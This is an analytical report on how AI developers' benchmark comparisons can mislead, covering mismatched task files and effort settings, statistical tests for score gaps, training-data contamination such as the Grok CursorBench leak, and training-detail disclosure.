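OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. Anthropic reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the benchmark's August 2026 task files, with later fixes, and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the new files, up from 66.1% according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results. Opus 5 scored 75.4%, up from 70.57%, the July figure given by gmagazine. The revision could therefore have raised both scores by around 5 to 7 points, though other parts of the setup may have changed too.

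So Meta's 68.3% for Opus 5 probably comes from an earlier release. Meta's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.7% with partial credit and 27.3% without, match the 62.72% and 27.34% that Steel.dev lists for a run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's co-authors. Meta may have taken the Opus 5 scores from Snorkel too. Readers could not check this against the official leaderboard, which had not been updated since June 25, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

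Marie reports that Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% and credited Anthropic for it. According to MindStudio, Google's table lists that score next to 59% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Citing the source doesn't make the two scores comparable. If Google tested its own model on the older files, the 16-point gap makes Gemini look worse than it is.

The disagreement on AutomationBench is far larger. In this benchmark from the software company Zapier, agents carry out business tasks across dozens of simulated apps. Anthropic's scores come from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) describes the benchmark in Meta's suite as 600 workflows, which may be a different set. Opus 5 scores 23 points higher in Meta's table and GPT-5.6 Sol 27 points higher, so the cause is probably the tasks or the scoring rather than either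 model. A different task set is the most likely explanation, but until Meta or Zapier confirms which tasks Meta used, Muse Spark's 49.6% can't be fairly compared with Fable 5.1's 31.4%.

The two companies report the same scores on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, because both take them from Artificial Analysis, so their tables can be combined. Fable 5.1 has 1853, Opus 5 has 1824, Muse Spark 1.3 has 1754 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 1545. These are Elo ratings, based on head-to-head comparisons as in chess, so a model's rating can change when others join the list. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* gives Opus 5's July rating as 1862. Readers should take all the ratings from the same date.

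### Unequal treatment of the old model

Even when a developer runs both of its own models, it may give the new one an advantage. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" effort and Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh", a lower setting. Laurent also gives results for the newer model at xhigh:

| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | Muse Spark 1.3, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 47.6% | 57.2% | 66.9% |
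| GDPval-AA v2 | 1615 | 1709 | 1754 |

On OSWorld 2.0, Meta's table implies a gain of 19.3 points, but the gain at equal effort is 9.6. The rest comes from a higher effort setting, which Meta had not yet released to customers on launch day, according to Tenten. It was available by September 5, when Laurent wrote about the model. The 9.6-point gain measures how much the model itself improved, while the 19.3-point gain measures the change in best attainable performance, provided that 1.2 had no higher setting of its own.

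Anthropic's AutomationBench scores have a similar problem. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. When safeguards interrupted Fable 5, it got a zero for the task, but when they interrupted Fable 5.1, another Claude model took over. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the fallback. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so readers can't correct for it.

The Toolathlon Verified comparison puts the new model, Fable 5.1, at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on but copied the older models' scores, obtained without safeguards, from its Opus 5 system card. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Mythos 5 scored 79.3%. Safeguards ended 4 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and Anthropic counted these as failures. If all four would otherwise have succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, which removes most of the apparent decline from Mythos 5. A fallback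 model helped with 11 other trials, and its effect on the score is unknown.

### When a developer can reuse a published score

Marie thinks a developer may quote a rival's result if the developer names the source and the test conditions are really the same. Marie also thinks this can be better than rerunning the rival's model in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned setup. The comparison becomes unfair when a new model gets a fresh run, a newer harness and a long search for the best settings, while its competitors are represented by old or low-effort results.

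Meta's rule instead favors its rivals. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* (April 2026) explains that the company generally reported the more favorable of a rival's published score and its own rerun, which slightly overstates rivals' ability. If two independent measurements of the same model each have a standard error of 2 points, taking the higher one adds about 1.1 points on average (the standard error divided by √π). For coding and agent tests, Meta used published scores and ran rivals' models itself only where none existed. It admits that its tools and prompts may not have suited those models. Both policies are defensible, but they bias the scores differently.

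Small differences in test conditions are acceptable if someone has measured their effect. On BenchCAD, a test of writing programs for technical drawings, Anthropic ran its models on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files and compared their scores with OpenAI's score on the full set. In earlier runs, scores on the sample had been within 0.01 of the full-set scores, on a scale of 0 to 1. That is precise enough to compare scores as far apart as Fable 5.1's 0.843 with tools and 0.437 without.

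Other differences prevent a developer from reusing old scores. The original AI judge for DRACO, a set of research questions, was no longer available, so Anthropic had to replace it. The DRACO paper had found that changing the judge could shift scores by 10 to 25 points but left the order of the systems unchanged. A developer could therefore compare models graded by the same judge, but not copy a score from the old judge into a table of scores from the new one.

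Arithmetic can sometimes identify the cause of a mismatch. Anthropic's Toolathlon score for Claude Opus 4.8 is 79.9%, against 76.2% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic traced the gap to 11 of the 324 leaderboard attempts, for which Toolathlon's own harness produced no record of any work. The leaderboard counts these attempts as failures. A score of 76.2% means about 247 successes. Dividing these by the 313 other attempts gives 78.9%, so the empty attempts explain 2.7 of the 3.7 points. The remaining point is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs.

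### How well developers' own scores hold up

Despite these cases, there is good evidence that developers do not routinely inflate their results on at least one benchmark. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own runs, using the best model from each developer for which it had a result.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
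| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so the table has one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed.)

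The check would not have caught modest inflation. Epoch AI's standard errors are 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points off to count as significantly different. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That could be chance or slightly better prompting. The sample includes only one model per developer, so it doesn't show whether the scores for each developer's other models are as accurate.

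GPQA-Diamond uses no harness or tools, so agreement on it doesn't show that developers' agent scores are equally reliable. But Anthropic's agent scores are also close to those on public leaderboards when the harness is the same. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores differ from the leaderboard's by half a point for Opus 5 and 2.5 points for Fable 5, and Fable 5's is the lower of the two. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a related set of research tasks, Anthropic's score is 1 point lower than the leaderboard's for Opus 5 and 3.3 points higher for Fable 5. Anthropic considers all these differences noise.

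Fable 5.1 scores well above Fable 5 on both benchmarks, whether the Fable 5 scores come from Anthropic or from the leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gain is 13.8 points using Anthropic's scores and 11.3 using the leaderboard's. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it is 27.9 points using Anthropic's and 31.2 using the leaderboard's.

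## Testing whether a score difference is larger than chance

Anthropic attributed gaps of up to 3.3 points between its own scores and a leaderboard's to noise. Readers can check a judgment like that with a short calculation, which can also show whether a new model's lead over its predecessor might be due to chance. They need to know how many questions and runs the tester used, and the check works much better if they also have the result for each question.

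### The two sources of chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different but equally good set might have favored the old model. A model may also get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a large imaginary pool and splits the variance of a score into two parts:

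variance of the score = (question variance + run variance) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions. Question variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and run variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same question. Adding questions reduces the effect of both, while adding runs reduces only the effect of run variance.

If the model answers each question once and gets a share *p* right, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, is then:

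SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 71% to 83%.

Whether to count question variance depends on which kind of accuracy the reader wants to compare. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The formula above suits generalized accuracy and gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

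Some published error bars cover only the variation between repeated runs and leave out the variation from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for this, since most people want to know about a model's underlying ability. The standard errors of up to 2 points that Anthropic gives for Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably have the same limitation. If the model's chances of solving the 66 tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the choice of tasks alone would produce a standard error of 3.6 points, while the variation between runs, with 15 runs of each task, would produce only 1.3.

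### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose an old model answers 152 of the 198 questions correctly and its successor 162. In this invented case, they disagree on 20 questions.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 147 | 5 | 152 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| Total | 162 | 36 | 198 |

The scores are 76.8% and 81.8%, a gap of 5.05 points. A reader who has only the totals would treat them as separate samples and combine their standard errors:

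old model: √(0.768 × 0.232 / 198) = 3.00 points

new model: √(0.818 × 0.182 / 198) = 2.74 points

difference: √(3.00² + 2.74²) = 4.1 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.9 to +13.0 points, so the new model could be worse. The p-value, which is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, is about 0.21.

But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by taking the new model's mark minus the old model's on each question. The result is +1 on 15 questions, −1 on 5 and 0 on 178. The variance of these differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

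variance: 20/198 − (10/198)² = 0.0985

standard error: √(0.0985 / 198) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The interval now runs from 0.7 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero.

With only 20 disagreements, an exact test is safer than this approximation. McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, counts only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.07%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in favor of the old model gives a p-value of 0.041.

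Readers can't tell from the two totals how often the models disagree. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that on tests with one answer per question the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that would be 3.0 points, or about 36 disagreements. If 23 of them favored the new model and 13 the old one, the scores would still be 152 and 162, but the p-value would be 0.13. The invented models agree more than most, so readers who have only the totals should use the rule of thumb and treat a gap of less than about 6 points on this benchmark as unproven.

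### How much repeated runs help

Miller gives an example where a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between runs of the same question is then twice the variance between questions, and averaging *K* runs per question multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Five runs of 198 questions therefore give a much less precise score than 990 separate questions, and testers should calculate the standard error from each question's average score across runs.

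Miller also estimates the smallest gap that a paired test on 198 questions would detect four times out of five, and gets 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 with ten. The calculation contains an arithmetic error. With the stated correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between the models' question scores should be 1/12 rather than 1/9, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. With either set of figures, a benchmark of this size will often miss a real gain of 3 points. Detecting that gain reliably, even without any run variance, would take about 970 questions by Miller's figures or 730 by the corrected ones.

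Averaging repeated runs often helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that without pairing, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

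Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each agent test on SWE-bench Verified ten times and found a typical standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. With that much variation, a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement four times out of five, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply to claims about the benchmark's 500 tasks, not to software repair in general.

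Repeated runs are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting in the results they discuss. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between questions. For example, a model that would otherwise get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will always get the first right and the second wrong at temperature zero.

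When two testers run the same model on the same questions, only run variance and differences in setup can make their scores differ. But when Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA-Diamond scores, it used standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points. If it averaged its usual 16 runs, run variance alone would give a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so the figures it used must also include question variance. A test without question variance could have detected smaller discrepancies, though it would also have had to allow for run variance in the developer's score.

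### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or translations of one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include the correlations between questions in the same group when calculating the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. When comparing two generations of a model, testers should group the paired differences in the same way, because a new model that has learned to solve one kind of problem may improve on every version of it.

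Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how a model's score varies when school mathematics problems share templates. When a small Qwen model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula accounts for such grouping by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. For *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.74, this factor is 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

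The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two projects. Clustered methods also become unreliable with so few groups. In the two-project design, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results. A developer could try the same with the old model's results.

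### Many benchmarks at once

If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, the probability that at least one difference has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A launch table with one significant gain among 20 rows is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. If the developer had run just two benchmarks, the threshold would be 0.025, and the invented model's p-value of 0.041 would not meet it. The count should include every benchmark the developer ran, even those it left out of the table. A buyer who chose one relevant benchmark before seeing any results doesn't need the correction.

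Ranking models also involves many comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired and clustered method to any number of models, which would suit a developer comparing a series of model generations.

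### Small benchmarks and scores near the ceiling

The usual standard error formula is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 30 questions in a contest correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval has no width, as if the model could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticizes Miller's approach for this reason. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, Miller's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

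For small benchmarks, Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval improve on the usual confidence interval. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%. The choice of interval matters little for a middling score on GPQA-Diamond. At 77%, the Wilson limits differ from the usual ones by only about half a percentage point.

A saturated benchmark cannot reliably distinguish two strong models, whichever interval is used. Suppose the old model gets 193 of 198 questions right. Even if the new model gets a perfect score, the two differ on only five questions, and five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. A single run therefore cannot show a significant improvement at the 5% level. This makes a tie near the maximum score poor evidence that two generations are equally capable.

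### What developers need to publish

| Published information | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks and of related groups | Estimate a rough standard error and judge whether clustering matters |
| Number of runs | Judge how much run variance remains |
| Standard errors, with the sources of variance they include | Test large gaps without pairing |
| Paired difference with its standard error | Test small gaps between two generations |
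| Outcome of every run on every question | Repeat all the tests, including exact and clustered ones |

Anthropic publishes some of the information needed for this test, including its usual number of trials. Vellum reports that the launch table for Fable 5.1 gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Even if both models' scores had errors of 4.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be 6.4 points, so the 27.9-point rise from Fable 5 (24.7%) to Fable 5.1 (52.6%) is far too large to be chance. The 4.3-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 (29.0%) could be chance.

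Other statements are harder to check. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 was slightly less accurate than Mythos 5 on factual questions, but "within error bars". These could be error bars on each score or on the difference between them. In the invented case, the separate intervals overlap widely (71–83% and 76–87%), yet the difference is significant in the paired test.

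A developer that runs both generations already has the data for a paired test. Outsiders can run one on some public benchmarks. In November 2026, Qiu downloaded task-by-task SWE-bench Verified results for 135 submissions, the latest from September. Wang urges leaderboards to release such results with several answers per question, so that readers can separate the two kinds of variance.

Developers can keep their test questions secret and still make a paired test possible. Miller suggests publishing the correlation *r* between the two models' question scores, from which a reader can calculate the paired standard error:

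SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the invented case, *r* is 0.70, and the formula gives the same 2.2 points as the full list of answers.

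## Training disclosures that a comparison needs

A gain can be too large to be due to chance and still come from training on the test questions. Readers therefore need information about training to judge whether two scores are valid, and also to explain why the new model did better. A few dates and one extra table of scores would do much to settle whether the scores are valid. Explaining a gain takes details that companies are much less willing to disclose, such as how much computing power they used.

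### Cutoff dates and benchmark dates

A model's training cutoff is the date of its newest training data. If a benchmark came out after the cutoff, the model can't have trained on it, though it may have trained on older public material that the questions came from.

A single cutoff date can mislead, because developers train models in stages. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and its card for Grok 4.6 both give January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But SpaceXAI used data from as late as June 2026 in a later stage of Grok 4.6's training, so that model could have seen a benchmark published in March. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a form that EU law requires and that the company updated for Grok 4.6, adds that the company keeps refining the model on new data after June. Developers should give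 the latest date for any stage and the snapshot it applies to.

### Searching the training data for test questions

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for eight-token sequences that match any of 208 benchmarks. The developers removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report scores. The highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples.

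That rate is a share of training documents, not of benchmark questions, so a low rate doesn't rule out heavy overlap with a benchmark. In a collection of 100 million documents, 0.026% is 26,000 documents, which could include every question of a typical benchmark many times over. Removing the matches makes the 18 reported scores more credible, but scores on the other 190 benchmarks don't have that protection.

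A search for shared words also misses paraphrases. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and similar devices, describes an added search for passages with similar meaning. That search covered only the fine-tuning data, a later and usually much smaller set of examples, so a paraphrased question in the pretraining data could still go unnoticed. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no detection method that works reliably for every type of contamination and every stage of training, so a clean scan makes contamination less likely but can't rule it out.

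Even a perfect scan wouldn't show how much the exposure changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect directly with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary secret, so a model without the secret could only guess. Singh trained one version of each model on the secrets for half the tasks and another version on the secrets for the rest, so every task had a score with exposure and a score without it.

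Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded or restructured the tasks, exposure still raised accuracy by 2.8 to 10.3 points. These figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because real questions can be solved without a secret and the training repeated each secret 64 times. In the case with the largest effect, accuracy rose only from 25% to 36%, so a model can see an answer many times and still get the question wrong.

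### Separate scores for clean and suspect questions

When benchmark questions may have appeared in a model's training data, developers can limit the effect on comparisons by reporting scores for clean and suspect questions separately. Suppose a 500-question benchmark came out after the old model's training cutoff but before the new model's, and the developer finds 100 of the questions in the new model's training data.

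| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions | 290 (58%) | 330 (66%) | 8 points |
| 400 clean questions | 228 (57%) | 240 (60%) | 3 points |
| 100 suspect questions | 62 (62%) | 90 (90%) | 28 points |

The gain on the clean questions is 3 points instead of 8. Both models need a score on the same clean questions because the suspect ones may be easier or harder. Here the suspect questions are slightly easier, as the old model's 62% shows.

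The inflation depends on the share of suspect questions, *c*, the model's score on them, *e*, and the score it would have had on them without exposure, *u*:

inflation = *c* × (*e* − *u*)

Nobody can observe *u*, but evaluators can estimate it from the old model's results. If the new model is 3 points better in general, it would have scored about 65% on the suspect questions. The inflation is then 0.2 × (90 − 65) = 5 points, which is the difference between the apparent gain and the clean one.

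By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the original 8-point gain on 500 questions is clearly larger than chance, but the corrected 3-point gain on 400 questions is not.

The clean set is reliable only if the scan caught the exposed questions. If it missed 48 of them, and exposure raised the new model's chance of answering each correctly by the same 25 points, the new model would gain 12 correct answers, which is its entire lead on the clean questions.

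### Grok and Cursor's own benchmark

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can also raise scores, and searching the training data for the benchmark's questions will not detect it. Grok's results on CursorBench involve both this problem and ordinary contamination.

CursorBench consists of coding tasks from real sessions in Cursor's software. Cursor criticizes the public SWE-bench sets because their tasks come from open repositories that end up in training data. It notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory.

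CursorBench later had a leak too. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data for that model, which Cursor and SpaceXAI trained jointly, accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor acknowledged this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, said the exact impact was unclear, and left the benchmark out of the launch results. On its leaderboard for version 3.2, Cursor marks Grok 4.5's scores with an asterisk and repeats the warning.

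In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI confirms that the model received extra training on anonymized Cursor workflow data. The card also includes CursorBench 3.2 scores from tests that Cursor ran. At high effort, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% and Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%. At xhigh, Grok 4.6 scored 70.8%, ahead of every other model tested. SpaceXAI does not warn about the leaked code where it reports these results.

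Cursor removed that code from the data for future models, but SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 from the already trained Grok 4.5 and also used Grok 4.5 to write training examples for it. Removing code from the data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so Grok 4.6 may well have inherited some of the advantage.

If a leak inflated both Grok models' scores, it distorted the comparison between them less than the comparison with rivals. Grok 4.6 led Claude Fable 5 by only 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 by 0.8, so even a small advantage could have put it in first place. When Cursor introduced new tasks in version 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 5.2 points below Opus 5. It also went from 3.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.3 behind. A leak would produce this pattern, but the new tasks are also longer, and Grok may be worse at long tasks.

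Training on workflow data from real coding sessions is a legitimate way to improve a coding model. It will probably help people who use Grok in Cursor, and CursorBench is a reasonable guide for them, but it is a poorer guide to coding in general. On DeepSWE, which has no connection to Cursor, Grok 4.6 scored 67% at xhigh effort, 7 points below Opus 5 and 6 below GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What explains an improvement

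Training details also help explain the gain from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. Both versions use the same pretrained base model. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI and Cursor lengthened the supplemental training, replaced the fine-tuning examples and added reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, on a wide range of tasks. Grok's rise from 15.7% to 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 therefore came from additional training, not from a bigger model.

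The step from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 is harder to interpret because the base model and the reinforcement learning both changed, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the new model has a larger base and went through a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more emphasis on problems that take many hours. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a family with about 1.5 trillion parameters. Before Grok 4.7's release, Elon Musk gave its size as 2.1 trillion, as reported in The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

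As with GPT-4, readers can confirm a gain without these details but can't explain it.

| Missing detail | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|
| Training computing | Whether the developer found better methods or spent more |
| Parameter count | Whether the gain came from a larger model |
| Shared or new base model | Whether the gain came from pretraining or later training, and whether old contamination carried over |
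| Later training stages | Whether the model improved broadly or practiced tasks like those in the test |
| Use of another model's outputs | Whether the developer made its own advance or learned from a competitor |

Readers can sometimes estimate a missing figure from others. A common approximation for training computing is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, multiplying 6 by 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations, almost exactly the training compute OpenAI published. The same calculation doesn't work for Grok 4.5. It is a mixture of experts, so the formula needs only the parameters that are active for each token, which are fewer than 1.5 trillion. SpaceXAI has disclosed the number of tokens only by ticking the box "more than 10 trillion" on the EU form. Using 1.5 trillion parameters would be too high and using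 10 trillion tokens would be too low, so the result wouldn't even set an upper or lower limit.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is especially hard to establish from outside. The market research firm IDC (2026) writes that OpenAI has cited Musk's acknowledgment under oath that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI outputs. On the EU form, SpaceXAI names its own Grok 4.3 as a source of synthetic data and mentions "other models" without identifying them. Even if customers don't care where an ability came from, forecasters should, because a company can catch up by learning from a rival's model but may need other methods to get ahead.

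### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, giving one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfied. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

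The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Training information was among the weakest areas. On average, companies satisfied 15% of the indicators on data properties, such as size and languages, and 26% of those on computing. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the computing used for the final training run. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests. OpenAI had reported this overlap for both GPT-3 and GPT-4, so its documentation got worse on this point.

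The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the general decline, because the list of companies changed. Five companies left, with an average of a little over 60 in 2024, and four joined, with an average of 21.5 in 2025. The published scores allow fairer comparisons:

| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
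| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average score fell about a third as much as the overall average. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and leaving them out reduces the fall to about 2 points. But large gains at IBM (+31) and Writer (+16) raise both of these averages. The other seven companies scored lower in 2025, and the median change was −6 with or without Anthropic and Mistral.

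Even that comparison isn't like for like, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The data therefore can't show how much of the remaining 6 points comes from greater secrecy and how much from a harder test.

Specific cases in which companies stopped disclosing information are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the amount of computing it used, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta lost a point for no longer giving the number of chips, although it published the chip type and total chip-hours for Llama 4, which are more useful for estimating computing. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency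 Index* (2025).

The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and some documentation has improved since. It gave xAI no points for disclosing the data used to build Grok 3. For Grok 4.6, xAI has published the approximate size, cutoff dates, main training stages and the model's origin in Grok 4.5. The training section of the model card still doesn't state the amount of compute used or include a contamination scan. The K2-Horizon developers, who release their models openly, did publish a scan.

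### Why developers withhold training details

Companies give competition as their main reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." Google told Wan and colleagues that it fears competitors could combine the amount of computing with the parameter count and other details to work out its approach.

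Google also cites security, arguing that attackers could use such details to reverse-engineer a model, and that knowing the sources of training data would help them plant harmful material there. Wan and colleagues infer a third reason, copyright, from the circumstances. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright suit, and a detailed list of sources could help other plaintiffs.

Wan and colleagues reply that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM satisfied every indicator on data, computing and other resources. This is only partly convincing, because IBM's Granite model cost about $10 million to build, by the company's own estimate, and its training methods are probably worth much less to competitors than a leading model's. The security argument may be weaker than it sounds, since Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and one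 might expect them to be more cautious about that.

None of these reasons justifies withholding separate scores on clean and suspect questions, because such scores reveal almost nothing about a model's design or data sources. A more likely obstacle is that a developer who publishes a lower score on clean questions will look worse next to a rival who publishes only the total. Developers would find it easier to publish separate scores if they all did so at once.

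Developers could publish ranges for computing and size. The ranges have to be narrow enough to separate two generations, unlike the EU form's top category of "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which probably includes most leading models. A ratio would be more useful and might reveal less. If SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.7 took two to three times as much computing as Grok 4.6, forecasters could relate the gain in performance to the extra computing without learning either total.

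An auditor could handle information that is too sensitive to publish even as ranges. A developer could let the auditor search the training data for benchmark questions and publish only the resulting scores. Google's pilot with an outside evaluator, in which neither side saw the other's confidential material, suggests such arrangements can work. The auditor would need access to the data from every training stage, including text written by other models, and would still be limited by current detection methods. Readers would also have to trust the auditor, though at present they have to rely on the developer alone.

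## Comparing generations when benchmarks change or old models are withdrawn

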